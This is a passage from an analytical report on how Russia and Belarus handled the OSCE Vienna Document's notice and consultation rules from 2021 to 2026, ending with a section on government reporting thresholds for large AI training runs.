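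A day earlier, Shoigu had spoken of two armies and three airborne formations. Russian commanders have often named whole formations that sent only a few battalions, so the force may have been smaller than it sounded, but his description still contradicted the delegate's.

The meeting ended without agreed recommendations because Russia opposed adopting any. When Ukraine raised the subject again at the end of the month, Russia replied that it had already stated its position and that the possibilities of Chapter III "have been exhausted", according to the OSCE's *1311th Plenary Meeting of the Council* (2021).

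### What went home and what stayed

On 22 April Shoigu declared the readiness check complete and ordered the troops back to their bases by 1 May. But an army from Siberia was to leave its equipment at a training area near Voronezh, within a few hours' drive of Ukraine, for use in the Zapad exercise in September.

American intelligence later concluded that most of the soldiers had gone home but much of the equipment and infrastructure had stayed near Ukraine, the Kyiv Post reported. Ukraine's delegation made a similar complaint in February 2022, in a statement attached to the OSCE's *84th (Special) Joint Meeting of the Permanent Council and the Forum* (2022). It said Russia had promised to return the weapons used in Zapad-2021 to their normal locations after the exercise, but most had remained where the exercise took place. The delegation said this equipment was near Ukraine's eastern border,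 not in Belarus, where Russian forces began arriving in large numbers only in January 2022.

Leaving the equipment in place shortened the warning Ukraine could expect the next time. Moving tanks and guns across Russia takes many trains and several weeks, and satellites can track the movement. Crews can travel much faster and attract less attention. The notification rules probably did not cover the parked vehicles, since those rules deal with troops in the field or gathering there.

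Russian troops began assembling near Ukraine again in November 2021. The United States counted about 100,000 on 30 January 2022.

### Union Resolve

The Russian-Belarusian exercise Union Resolve was scheduled for 10 to 20 February 2022. Neither country gave notice of it under the Vienna Document. On 21 January, Major General Andrei Nekrashevich, who was in charge of combat training in the Belarusian army, said that almost all of Belarus's armed forces would take part, along with Russian airborne troops and units from Russia's Eastern Military District. On 7 February, the Belarusian leader, Alexander Lukashenko, said the exercise could be directed against Ukraine and NATO if necessary.

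On 9 February, Lithuania made a Chapter III request to Belarus, also on behalf of Latvia and Estonia, asking how many troops and weapons were taking part and when the Russians would leave. Belarus answered on 11 February, within the time limit, and attended consultations with 36 states on 14 February and the joint meeting two days later. But it never gave a total. It said the exercise was below the Vienna Document's thresholds, threatened nobody and was not close to the Latvian or Lithuanian border.

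Belarus also said that some of the Russian units on its territory were not part of Union Resolve but were helping to defend stretches of the southern border that its own forces could not reinforce. Dividing the troops between an exercise and a border operation could bring the exercise below 9,000 troops, much as splitting one large exercise into two can. The American delegation therefore asked whether all the troops were under a single operational command, since Belarus had called the whole undertaking one "complex event".

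Even if the two activities had separate commands, Belarus's answer did not address the duty to give notice when 9,000 or more troops enter the zone from outside. The Eastern Military District is in Siberia and the Far East, outside the zone, and the United States estimated that Russia had moved about 30,000 troops into Belarus. Some of them, such as the paratroopers, probably came from bases west of the Urals, but the same threshold applies to troops who move within the zone to concentrate in one place. Belarus's claim would be credible only if the American figure was several times too high or the troops had gathered in small, separate groups.

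Inspectors could have checked this, but Belarus had refused a Latvian inspection, citing the Covid-19 pandemic. Many governments had accepted the pandemic as force majeure in 2020, but it was a poor reason in February 2022 for a country receiving tens of thousands of foreign soldiers. Latvia said that Russia had suspended inspections on the same grounds, while Canada complained that Russian inspectors were still regularly visiting other countries.

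Belarus invited Lithuanian and Latvian observers to the last phase of the exercise, from 18 to 20 February. Lithuania welcomed the offer, but it said that voluntary visits could not replace the agreed ones. Lithuania had given notice of its own upcoming exercises with allied forces and was about to receive two Belarusian officers as observers.

### Ukraine's second request and the late reply

On 11 February, the day Belarus answered the Baltic states, Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, asked Russia for the purpose, exact location and end date of its military activity, the names and strength of the units, the types of equipment and the chain of command.

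The 48 hours ran out on 13 February, and Kuleba announced that Russia had not replied. Russia sent a letter a few hours later. Suspilne, the Ukrainian public broadcaster, reports in *The Foreign Ministry explained why they do not consider Russia's letter* that Ukraine refused to count the letter as an answer because it was late, contained none of the requested information and was marked as falling outside the Vienna Document procedure.

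The Russian Foreign Ministry gave a different account, saying that it could have ignored the request because Ukraine had described Crimea as temporarily occupied, but had replied out of a commitment to openness. In the reply, Russia stated that it was conducting no "unusual" activity near Ukraine and that there was therefore no reason to start the procedure. It also accused Ukraine of shelling civilians in Donbas. On 14 February Russia sent a second letter saying that it would not attend the consultations or any joint meeting and that it opposed any decision there.

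The lateness mattered little, since the Vienna Document sets no penalty for it and Ukraine could ask for consultations either way. The letters would have been no more useful if they had arrived on time, because even by Russia's own account neither contained a number, a place or a date.

### From 14 to 24 February

Russia missed all four Chapter III meetings that week, including the two about its troops in Belarus.

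| Date | Meeting | Activity discussed | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 April 2021 | Consultations, 39 states | Russian forces near Ukraine and in Crimea | Absent |
| 14 April 2021 | Joint meeting | The same | Attended and opposed any recommendations |
| 14 February 2022 | Consultations, 36 states | Union Resolve and other activity in Belarus | Absent |
| 15 February 2022 | Consultations, 44 states | Russian forces near Ukraine and in Crimea | Absent |
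| 16 February 2022 | Joint meeting | Union Resolve and other activity in Belarus | Absent |
| 18 February 2022 | Joint meeting | Russian forces near Ukraine and in Crimea | Absent |

On 14 February, while diplomats questioned Belarus, OSCE Secretary General Helga Schmid sent the participating States a formal early warning of possible escalation.

On Tuesday the Russian defence ministry announced that some units had finished their exercises and were returning to base. Konstantin Gavrilov, the head of Russia's delegation to the Vienna talks on military security, told TASS that the troop movements were regular combat training and did not require notice. Ukrinform's *Russia demonstrates total disregard for OSCE principles* reports that Ukraine's ambassador, Yevhenii Tsymbaliuk, told the consultations that Russia had never followed the recommendations other states made in April 2021.

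On Wednesday the Belarusian foreign minister, Vladimir Makei, promised that no Russian soldier or vehicle would remain in Belarus after the exercise. At the joint meeting that afternoon, Ukraine asked when the withdrawal would begin and how long it would take, but got no schedule. Ukraine said that Russia had moved 15 battalion groups to Belarus, most of them near the Ukrainian border. Russian diplomats attended a regular session of the Forum for Security Co-operation that day and, according to Britain, said that Russia would never take part in the Chapter III procedure.

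Shelling increased sharply in Donbas on Thursday, and a shell hit a kindergarten in government-held Stanytsia Luhanska. At the OSCE Permanent Council, the Russian delegation ridiculed Western warnings of an invasion. The OSCE's *1355th Plenary Meeting of the Council* (2022) contains the delegation's list of dates when the attack was supposed to have come, from April 2021 to the day before the meeting.

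On Friday 18 February the two bodies met again, this time about Russia. The OSCE's *85th (Special) Joint Meeting of the Permanent Council and the Forum* (2022) records Ukraine's estimate of 126,500 to 150,000 Russian troops near its borders and in Crimea, in 87 to 100 battalion groups, with more than 1,800 tanks and 4,800 armoured combat vehicles. The United States gave a total of 169,000 to 190,000, which was higher partly because it included Russia's National Guard, other internal security units and the Russian-led forces in eastern Ukraine. Neither country saw any sign of the withdrawal Moscow had announced.

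Union Resolve was due to end on Sunday 20 February. That day Belarus's defence minister, Viktor Khrenin, announced that Belarusian and Russian forces would keep training together, citing military activity near the borders and the fighting in Donbas. On Monday President Putin recognised the two separatist republics in Donbas as independent states and ordered troops into them. Early on Thursday 24 February Russia invaded Ukraine from several directions, and the troops in Belarus advanced on Kyiv.

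### Russia's argument and the text

In both years, Russia argued that these were scheduled training movements on its own territory, too small or too ordinary to require notice. The wording of the rules partly supported this argument, since the thresholds for exercises apply only to a single activity under one command. If dozens of brigades had each trained separately near Ukraine, Russia might not have had to give notice of any exercise, even with 150,000 soldiers in the region.

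However, the rule on concentrations applies to troops gathered in one place, whether or not they are training together. In April 2021 Ukraine counted 28 battalion groups permanently based near the border. Subtracting these from Ukraine's lower estimate for February 2022 leaves 59 that had come from elsewhere, or about 86,000 troops if they were spread evenly among the groups. To stay within the rule, Russia would have had to keep them in at least ten separate concentrations, each with fewer than 9,000 troops and below the limits for tanks, armoured vehicles and guns.

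Russia was almost certainly required to give notice well before Ukraine asked for an explanation. The troops were spread over many camps, and the text does not define how far apart two points of concentration must be to count as separate, so a determined lawyer could defend Russia's silence about each camp. But the invasion that began on 24 February was coordinated, and it is very unlikely that the forces for it had gathered as ten or more unrelated groups.

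The no-notice exemption would not have helped Russia, because it only delays notice until the activity starts, and some of these units had been in the field for weeks or months by mid-February. Russia also undermined any such defence by describing the movements as scheduled.

Russia mostly replied that its activities did not require notice, but other states may ask about an activity even if it does not require notice. Chapter III covers "unusual and unscheduled" activity, and Austria had pointed out in April 2021 that this includes activity below the thresholds. In February 2022, Gavrilov and the Russian Foreign Ministry nevertheless gave the same reason for refusing to take part.

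Russia disputed the word "unscheduled". In TASS's *Ukraine’s request for consultations under Vienna Document groundless*, its delegation describes the exercises as "routine and scheduled". But if Russia had planned a large activity long in advance, it should have put it in the annual calendar and given 42 days' notice. If the activity was too small for that, Russia could have settled the matter by giving a figure for its size, but it did not. Sweden told the joint meeting on 18 February that the state answering a request has no special right to decide whether its own behaviour is unusual. This must be right, because otherwise any government could end the procedure by declaring its military activity normal.

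Russia's complaints about Ukraine do not change this. Ukraine kept a large force in Donbas, where it was fighting Russian-led troops. Russia said it had never made a Chapter III request about that force because it expected no answer. Russia could have asked anyway, then shown the other states Ukraine's answer or its refusal to give one.

Russia was more open about activity it did not have to announce, such as naval exercises, including one with more than 30 ships in the Black Sea. It had been similarly open about its exercises east of the Urals.

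### What the refusals told other governments

Britain drew the strongest conclusion from Russia's behaviour. Its delegation said on 18 February that three months of refusals led to "the only logical conclusion", that Russia's intentions were malign. But Britain already had intelligence about Russian plans and had been warning of an invasion for weeks. The United States said on 11 February, the day Ukraine made its request, that more than 140,000 Russian troops could attack at any moment. Both governments had reached their main judgement before Russia's answer was due.

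States that were less sure of an invasion did not clearly change their minds either. Latvia thought the refusal showed a wish to put pressure on Ukraine and raise tension in the region, a much weaker claim than a prediction of full-scale war. Germany and France noted Russia's announcement that troops were going home and said they would hold Russia to its word, but they had not yet seen convincing evidence. Ukraine warned that a military option remained, but said it was still convinced that diplomacy would prevail.

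The refusals were hard to interpret because Russia had also given Ukraine no proper explanation in 2014, while it was seizing Crimea, and in April 2021, when it did not invade. Like a missing notice, a refusal is a weak warning if the government also refuses when it plans no attack.

Belarus's cooperation was no more reliable as a sign. Belarus replied on time, attended its meetings, invited observers and assured Ukraine that the manoeuvres posed no threat. The EU compared this favourably with Russia's absence, and Canada and Britain acknowledged that Belarus had taken part. Eight days after the joint meeting on Union Resolve, Russian forces invaded Ukraine from Belarus.

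The end date of Union Resolve was probably the most useful piece of information. Other governments could compare it with what happened, and by the evening of 20 February, four days before the invasion, they knew that the Russians had broken a specific promise by staying. But the date was public, so these governments did not need Chapter III to learn it, and satellites showed more troops arriving near Ukraine throughout that week.

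The procedure was more useful for diplomacy than for warning. Oleh Nikolenko, the Ukrainian foreign ministry's spokesman, called the parallel meetings on Russia and Belarus part of a strategy of "diplomatic deterrence". The meetings gave smaller states a formal occasion to question a much stronger country, and 44 states attended the consultations on 15 February. Russia and Belarus also had to put their explanations on record shortly before the invasion discredited them. This probably made it easier for other governments to agree quickly on who was responsible for the war, although the invasion itself left little doubt.

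The meetings failed to deter Russia. On 18 February Ukraine asked the other states to go beyond recommendations that Russia would ignore and work out concrete steps in Brussels and their own capitals. Lehti (2023), in *Use and abuse of international law*, criticised governments for waiting until the invasion to impose their main economic sanctions. Earlier sanctions might have shown that the threats were serious, but they would also have left governments with less to threaten before Russia had attacked, and there is no good way to tell which effect would have been stronger.

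### The effect of the spring alarm

The buildup of April 2021 ended without an invasion, and Russia used this to discredit later warnings. In a statement to the Permanent Council on 17 February 2022, it listed April first among the supposed invasion dates and predicted that new ones would soon follow. It also quoted several Ukrainian leaders who had doubted the warnings. Oleksii Danilov, the secretary of the National Security and Defence Council, had dismissed reports of an invasion in early November 2021 as part of an information operation, and President Zelensky had asked for proof that an attack was coming.

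Russia chose these quotations to suit its argument, but the doubts were real. On 25 January 2022 the Ukrainian defence minister, Oleksii Reznikov, said there was no reason to expect a full-scale invasion that day, because Russia had not formed the necessary strike force. Almost until the invasion began, Ukraine's leadership and French defence intelligence apparently doubted that it would happen.

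It is harder to show that the previous spring's false alarm caused these doubts. Reznikov cited the Russian force then facing Ukraine, not the earlier alarm. French armed forces chief General Thierry Burkhard said after the invasion that French analysts had thought conquering Ukraine would cost Russia too much and that it had other options. Ukrainian leaders also had an economic reason to sound calm. Zelensky estimated in late January that the tension had already cost the country at least $12.5 billion, and a senior member of his party put the loss at $2 billion to $3 billion a month.

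The spring 2021 buildup may still have mattered indirectly, because it gave anyone inclined to think that Putin was bluffing a recent example of a huge deployment that ended in negotiations and a partial withdrawal. After that buildup, President Biden telephoned Putin and met him at a summit in Geneva in June 2021, so it was reasonable to think that Russia had massed its troops to get attention and might be doing so again.

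Other officials drew the opposite lesson from the same events. They concluded that Russia could promise to withdraw and still leave much of the invasion force in place. In February 2022 Ukraine's delegation rejected Russia's new announcements of withdrawal because of the equipment left behind in 2021. Latvia and the United States stressed that this was the second unexplained buildup within a year.

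## The Vienna Document during the war in Ukraine, 2022 to 2026

Russia went to war without renouncing the Vienna Document. In August 2022 Sergei Shoigu told a conference in Moscow that it remained "formally in force" but had no prospect of working in practice, according to Rosa Hernández in *Russia Refuses Annual Vienna Document Data Exchange* (2023). Most other states have kept using it, though increasingly among themselves.

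### How the exchange with Russia ended

During the 2021 buildup, Russia still accepted a Swiss inspection in the Voronezh and Belgorod regions. Early in 2022, it announced it would host no more inspections or evaluation visits, citing the pandemic. The German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025) treats this as a temporary suspension and dates Russia's permanent retreat to March 2022, after the invasion.

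Other governments then cut back what they gave Russia. In July 2022 the Czech Republic suspended its commitments towards Moscow, and in November Ukraine said it would not take part in the next exchange of data. Russia notified the other states on 16 January 2023 (Novaya Gazeta Europe, *Kremlin refuses to disclose military data to OSCE members*, 2023) that it would withhold its own data. Konstantin Gavrilov, who signed the notification letter, wrote that anything Russia handed over would certainly reach the Czechs and Ukrainians. He also accused 29 states of sending some notices late or not at all, and the Netherlands of taking Russia off its mailing list. The United States replied that it still sent everything required to every state, including Russia.

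Nikolay Kobrinets of the Russian Foreign Ministry told TASS in March 2023 that verification had become a source of intelligence for Ukraine's army. "We do not renounce our obligations," he said, but he added that Russia's next steps would depend on what others did.

A country at war can reasonably worry about giving away intelligence, since a list of its brigades with their locations and strengths would help an enemy choose targets. Ukraine had the same reason to withhold its own list. But Russia had closed its territory to inspectors and refused to explain its troop movements before any of the steps it complained about. It has also withheld much more than the locations of its brigades. The US State Department (2025) found that in 2024 Russia sent no defence plans, calendar or notices of exercises, only quarterly summaries with nothing new in them.

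### Who still takes part

In February 2023 an official from one of the OSCE states told Rosa Hernández that 50 of the 57 had supplied their data for the year. Armenia, Mongolia, Poland and Ukraine had reported a delay, and Russia, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan had sent nothing. Nearly three years later, in a letter printed in the OSCE's *Thirty-Second Meeting of the Ministerial Council* (2025), the chair of the Forum for Security Co-operation wrote that the exchange "remained at a high rate". The chair added that some states still gave no information, or did not give it to everyone, but didn't name or count them.

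The table gives the most recent detailed information on the states with gaps in their record and on Belarus. Most of it comes from the State Department's report on 2024.

| State | Yearly data on forces | Inspections and exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | None since December 2021 | No inspections, no notices of exercises |
| Ukraine | Announced in November 2022 that it would withhold them | Said it would also stop some routine notices |
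| Belarus | No problem found in 2024 | Says it is open to inspections |
| Poland | Late for 2023 | Inspections paused, but it hosted a voluntary observation in 2024 |
| Armenia | None since December 2019 | Inspections paused, no notices |
| Kyrgyzstan | Last sent for 2014 | No notice of allied exercises it hosted in September 2024 |
| Uzbekistan | Last sent for 2003 | No notice of an exercise with India in April 2024 |

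Three of these states stopped sending data before the invasion, for reasons that had little to do with Ukraine. Armenia cited its conflict with Azerbaijan. Kyrgyzstan was not connected to the OSCE's communications network in 2024. Germany says Azerbaijan applies the Vienna Document only to a limited extent, but the US State Department found that Azerbaijan met all its commitments in 2024.

Poland's record gives some support to Russia's complaints. At the end of 2024 Poland, like Russia, was still pausing inspections and officially citing Covid-19 as the reason. The State Department makes a finding against Russia but only mentions Poland's pause. The pandemic was by then a poor excuse for any country, and Poland's real concern was probably intelligence, since in 2025 it rejected a Belarusian offer of mutual inspections up to 80 kilometres from the border, saying Belarus would pass the results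 to Moscow.

Inspections continue elsewhere. In 2024 Turkmenistan accepted a team led by Lithuania, and Tajikistan accepted one requested by Greece and the United States. The German Federal Foreign Office reports that in 2025 Germany carried out one inspection under the quotas and 14 additional measures agreed with ten states. Germany also joined the United States in showing foreign visitors an airfield, a military facility and a new weapon system. This work keeps inspectors trained and gives smaller countries a view of their neighbours, but it provides no information about what the Russian army is doing, which is what most European governments want to know.

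The State Department has not withdrawn its findings that in 2022 Belarus failed to give notice of the Russian forces on its territory, invite observers or consult its Baltic neighbours in good faith. Belarus's next large exercise with Russia was therefore a chance to repair its reputation.

### Zapad-2025

Russia had planned to hold Zapad in 2023, but in August of that year Britain's defence ministry judged that Russia had probably cancelled the exercise because too few troops and too little equipment were available. The next Zapad was set for September 2025. In October 2024 a Belarusian defence official, Valery Revenko, said that more than 13,000 troops would take part, enough to require observers. He later warned that Belarus would not invite Poland, Latvia or Estonia, which he said had failed to host Belarusian observers. Excluding them from an exercise of that size would have broken the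 Vienna Document's rules.

In May 2025 Belarus announced that it and Russia had agreed to cut Zapad-2025 by almost half and move it inland (Taranov, 2025, *Russia and Belarus Decrease Parameters of Zapad-2025 Joint Military Exercise*). Belarus had originally set aside nearly all the ranges in the Brest and Grodno regions, which border Poland, but the main events took place near Barysau, in the centre of the country. Officials said they would still inform all the OSCE states and invite observers. In June a deputy foreign minister made the invitations depend on whether NATO states invited Belarusians in return. Belarus could set this condition because the exercise was now below 13,000 troops, which left it free to choose whom to invite.

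The exercise ran from 12 to 16 September. On 15 September, American officers in uniform watched part of it near Barysau, and the Belarusian defence minister, Viktor Khrenin, told them they could see whatever interested them. Belarus said that 23 countries had sent observers, including two other NATO members, Turkey and Hungary. On 11 September, Belarus had released 52 prisoners after talks with an American envoy, and the United States had eased sanctions on its state airline.

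The numbers again depended on what people counted.

| Source | In Belarus | In both countries |
|---|---|---|
| Belarus, October 2024 | No separate figure | More than 13,000 |
| Belarus, after May 2025 | No separate figure | Not more than 13,000 |
| Lithuanian military intelligence, August 2025 | 8,000, including 2,000 Russians | About 30,000 |
| Belarus, during the exercise | About 7,000, including 1,000 Russians | No figure |
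| President Putin, 16 September 2025 | No separate figure | 100,000 |

Taranov estimates that the original plan was for 22,000 to 26,000 troops, which would fall to 13,000 or fewer if halved. Belarus finally reported 7,000, which suggests a starting figure nearer 14,000. He also writes that the number first planned for Belarus alone was three to five times Lithuania's total of 30,000. That would mean 90,000 to 150,000 troops, which is close to the number President Zelensky warned of in February 2025 but far above anything Belarus had announced.

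Belarus's figures for its own territory look sound. Taranov cites counts by Belarusian railway workers, according to which 88 wagons had brought Russian troops and equipment for the exercise by 10 September. The equivalent counts were 1,286 for Zapad-2021 and 7,635 for Union Resolve. He estimates the Russian contingent at only 350 to 500 soldiers, based on the number of passenger wagons. Others may have come by road or air, but Belarus was more likely overstating the Russian presence than hiding it.

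Putin's figure of 100,000 is harder to compare with the 13,000 because it covered activity at 41 training grounds, with 333 aircraft and 247 ships and submarines. Many of those people were therefore not land troops, and some may have been outside the zone. Even by Lithuania's much lower estimate, about 22,000 people were exercising on the Russian side. If 13,000 of them were land troops in a single activity inside the zone, Russia should have invited observers from every participating State. The officers near Barysau could see the smaller, less threatening part of the exercise.

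Belarus said the changes were meant to reduce tension, and there is a good case for taking that seriously. A few hundred or even 2,000 Russian troops in central Belarus could not have invaded Poland or marched on Kyiv. Neighbours could check this from satellite images and railway traffic without trusting Alexander Lukashenko, whose government had also promised that the 2022 exercise was harmless. Taranov, who is very suspicious of both governments, agrees that Zapad-2025 posed no threat of a full-scale invasion.

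He attributes the cut to a shortage of troops. Russia was trying to take the rest of Donetsk region and push into Ukraine's northern border regions, and had few soldiers to spare for an exercise. The shortage is the best explanation for the small Russian contingent, and the cancellation in 2023 supports it. But the shortage doesn't explain why the exercise moved away from Poland, since a small force could have trained near Grodno as easily as near Barysau.

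Publicity better explains the move and the invitations. The invitations were selective, and the American visit came during a rapprochement that had already brought Lukashenko some sanctions relief. But a government that wants something from Washington also has reason to avoid frightening its neighbours, so good publicity in this case required an exercise that was in fact harmless. The shortage probably determined how many Russians came, and Belarus used it to its advantage.

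Other parts of the exercise were less reassuring. In August Khrenin told Lukashenko that it would include planning for the use of nuclear weapons and of Oreshnik, Russia's new intermediate-range missile, neither of which the Vienna Document counts. Belarus also hosted allied exercises from 1 to 6 September with 2,000 troops from five countries, and one Russian unit took part in both events. These 2,000 troops and the 8,000 that Lithuania estimated for Zapad would together exceed the 9,000 that require notice, but they are counted separately because the first exercises ended before Zapad began.

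Belarus's restraint could do little to reassure Poland after about twenty Russian drones entered Polish airspace on the night of 9 September. Poland closed its border with Belarus on the 12th.

### Proposals to repair the rules

In 2010 the states agreed to update the Vienna Document every five years and to adopt individual changes in between, known as Vienna Document Plus decisions. Under one of these, adopted in 2012, a state that holds no exercise above the thresholds should give notice of at least one smaller exercise a year. Neighbours can compare later activity with that exercise, but the state chooses which one to report and can pick an unimportant one, as Soviet officials probably did in 1976. Armenia, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan have ignored the decision.

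The update of the Vienna Document due in 2016 was never adopted, and Germany blames Russia. In 2019 Germany and 33 co-sponsors, including all the NATO members, Sweden, Finland, Georgia and Ukraine, submitted a package of amendments, all of which Russia rejected. The package is the fullest official version of Western ideas for updating the document, though some proposals came from elsewhere and have opponents other than Russia.

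| Proposal | Gap it would close | Main backers | Main opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower thresholds | Exercises kept just below the present limits | Sponsors of the 2019 package | Russia |
| More openness about snap exercises | The no-notice exemption | Sponsors of the 2019 package | Russia |
| Counting linked exercises together | Divided exercises | Neutral states in the early 1980s, Western analysts since | NATO members in the early 1980s |
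| More inspections | The quota of three a year | Sponsors of the 2019 package | Russia |
| Independent fact-finding | Empty answers to Chapter III requests | Western governments and Ukraine after 2014 | Russia |
| Notice of naval exercises | No duty to announce purely naval exercises | Russia | The United States and its allies |

Lowering the thresholds would be the simplest change. If notice began at 5,000 troops, Belarus would have had to announce its 7,000 in 2025, and a state that now splits 16,000 troops into two exercises to avoid giving notice would need four. Running four separate commands takes more effort and looks less natural, so evasion would be harder but still possible. Every army that trains with a brigade, including those of NATO members, would have to send many more notices.

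Six weeks' notice would remove the surprise that snap exercises depend on. A more workable rule would let these exercises begin without warning, but admit observers on the first day instead of after 72 hours and make explicit that the limits on large exercises apply. Armies could still test their readiness, but Russia could no longer call a snap exercise of 150,000 troops during a crisis without clearly breaking the rule.

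The most direct way to deal with Zapad would be for the states to agree to count linked exercises as one if they are close in time and place and share a scenario, whoever commands them. The rule would also apply to NATO, which in the first half of 2024 ran Steadfast Defender, a series of linked exercises with about 90,000 personnel. Western governments that count each exercise in a series separately would have to stop, which may be why analysts have pushed the idea harder than ministries have.

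More inspections would make all these rules easier to check. Three inspections of 48 hours cover at most six days a year, and before the war other states often used up Russia's quota months before its autumn exercises. Doubling the quota would raise the coverage to twelve days, still a small part of the year, but governments could save some inspections for September. A larger quota would not help when the host closes its borders to inspectors altogether, as Russia has since 2022.

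Western governments wanted the OSCE to be able to send its own fact-finding team, which would make Chapter III less dependent on the suspected state's explanation. Such a team would probably have got no further into Crimea in 2014 than the national officers did. It might have done more good in Belarus in February 2022, where the government was at least taking part in the procedure and would have found it harder to dismiss a request from the OSCE than one from Latvia.

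Naval exercises are the clearest case in which Russia wanted more openness and the West did not. The United States has resisted such openness since the Stockholm talks, and naval mobility matters more to it than to Russia. Regional rules are possible, since the European Leadership Network (2025) lists a separate document on naval measures in the Black Sea among existing OSCE tools. The Vienna Document has a similar gap for purely air exercises.

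Drones raise a newer problem, because they let a small unit launch attacks that once needed many more soldiers or aircraft, and counts of troops and tanks would miss such a unit. Researchers have developed responses to this problem further than governments have. *Reducing Military Risks through OSCE Instruments* (2021), an essay published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, proposes that states share information on the features of partly autonomous weapons and their doctrine for using them. Miotto's *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* proposes that states inside and outside the OSCE region borrow from the document for measures on military AI. Both proposals concern what weapons can do and how armies intend to use them, which troop thresholds cannot measure.

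### Russia's refusal and the case for the present text

Before 2022 Russia said it would not discuss new measures while NATO was trying to contain it and building up forces near its borders. Since the invasion it has added the argument about intelligence. At the OSCE's ministerial meeting in December 2025, Belarus and Russia jointly objected that talks on military security had moved into small groups that did not include all 57 states. They also set conditions for serious negotiations, including an end to sanctions and respect for "equal and indivisible security", the principle that no state or alliance should strengthen itself at another's expense. Amending the Vienna Document would thus have to wait for a much larger settlement.

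The argument about intelligence is stronger now than it was in 2019, when Russia rejected the Western package but was not yet fighting a full-scale war. The older argument about containment supports accepting the package, because if Russia feared NATO's growing exercises, lower thresholds and more inspections would have given it more information about them. Its refusal makes more sense if it cared more about being free to conceal its own exercises than about getting information that was largely available from NATO's public announcements.

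Even governments that dislike Russia's reasons for opposing changes to the Vienna Document have grounds for keeping it as it is. The failures of 2022 were mainly failures to follow the document, and stricter rules would not have made states more willing to comply. In negotiations on a new version, every state would have a veto and could demand something in return for its agreement, which could endanger a data exchange that about fifty states still carry out. Neighbours that want further measures can already agree on them between themselves, as Germany has with ten states.

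This is a good argument for not reopening the document during the war, but a weaker one for keeping it unchanged afterwards. Clearer rules can take away a government's excuses, even if they can't compel it to comply. A rule based on dates and places would have left much less to argue about after Zapad-2017. Western governments could also settle among themselves, without Russia's permission, whether they would accept such a rule for their own exercises.

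The OSCE is struggling to keep operating. Finland, which chaired it in 2025, said one state had prevented agreement on that year's budget. In June 2026 the OSCE secretariat still described the Vienna Document as binding on all 57 states. Ministers met in Lugano on 3 and 4 December 2026. As the meeting opened, the OSCE (2026) announced a call for renewed commitment to dialogue and co-operative security, and at the close it reported a call to maintain its ability to act.

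## Duties and proposals to report AI training runs, 2021 to 2026

While the European rules on exercises were breaking down, governments began to write reporting rules for the training of large AI models. These rules also use numerical thresholds, but most are set in arithmetic operations instead of troops. They require companies to inform regulators, and no government has yet promised to tell a rival government about a training run.

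### How to measure a training run

A training run produces an AI model from data, which for a language model is mostly text. Software cuts the text into tokens (words or parts of words). The model predicts each token, and the software then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions slightly. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the run, usually given in FLOP (floating-point operations).

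The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for AI companies, gives a common approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is a count of operations. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about

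6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

A developer can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their top speed and the share of that speed they reach. One of the Commission's examples uses a chip with a top speed of 989 trillion operations a second, running at half that speed. With 20,000 such chips, the run above would take about 42 days.

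The formula works for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token, but many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. If a model with 400 billion parameters used 40 billion for each token, training it on the same 15 trillion tokens would take only about 3.6 × 10^24 operations. Two models that a company describes as equally large can therefore fall on opposite sides of a threshold.

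As with troops, the total also depends on what people count. Under the Commission's guidelines, developers include later fine-tuning and the compute they spend generating private training data. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute used for all 100. Developers leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the compute that went into a "parent" model whose abilities they transfer to a smaller one (distillation).

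### The American order of 2023

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, powerful models with possible military or other dangerous uses (Federal Register, 2023). They had to report "ongoing or planned" training, how they protected it from theft or sabotage, who held the finished model's parameters, and the results of tests for dangerous abilities. The provisional threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The run of 3.6 × 10^25 operations would have been well below the general threshold.

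The order also required anyone acquiring or holding a computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second to report its location and total computing power. A cluster running at half that speed could perform 10^26 operations in 23 days. This requirement resembles the yearly exchange of data on forces under the Vienna Document, since a government learns from it what a company could do, not only what it plans to do next.

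Under another provision, the department was to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The report would name the customer and disclose the training run. The US government would have learned about some foreign runs from American companies, without any promise from the customer's government. In that respect, the rule was closer to intelligence gathering than to a confidence-building measure.

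On 26 January 2024, the Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. That September it proposed a permanent system of quarterly notices (Federal Register, 2024). A company would email the department by 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January, listing any training run above 10^26 operations that was under way or planned for the next six months. The department would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. After its last large run, a company would have to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing to report. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time.

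The proposal defined a training run as any process by which a model "learns from data using computing power", so fine-tuning counted. But the quarterly schedule did not guarantee advance notice. If a company decided on 20 April to begin a run on 1 May and finished it by the end of June, its first notice of the run would be due on 15 July.

The information was to stay confidential and be used for national defence. Commerce relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information about industries that support the military. It wanted to know which models American companies were building, so that arms manufacturers could use them and the government could decide whether to stimulate their development. It also wanted to prepare for hostile states' use of such models. A rival government would have had no access to the notices, and their stated purpose would have done little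 to reassure it.

The proposed reporting rule never took effect. AGORA's database of AI policy documents lists it as not finalised (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024), and President Trump revoked the order behind it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). A president can quickly end a duty that rests on an executive order, whereas the promises in the Vienna Document bind a state even after its government changes.

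### Notice to the European Commission

The European Union's AI Act imposes the clearest duty now in force to report a model before it is finished. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is among the most capable, and so may pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm to the public or the EU market. The provider must notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks of the model passing the threshold or of learning that it will. The run of 3.6 × 10^25 operations is more than three times the threshold.

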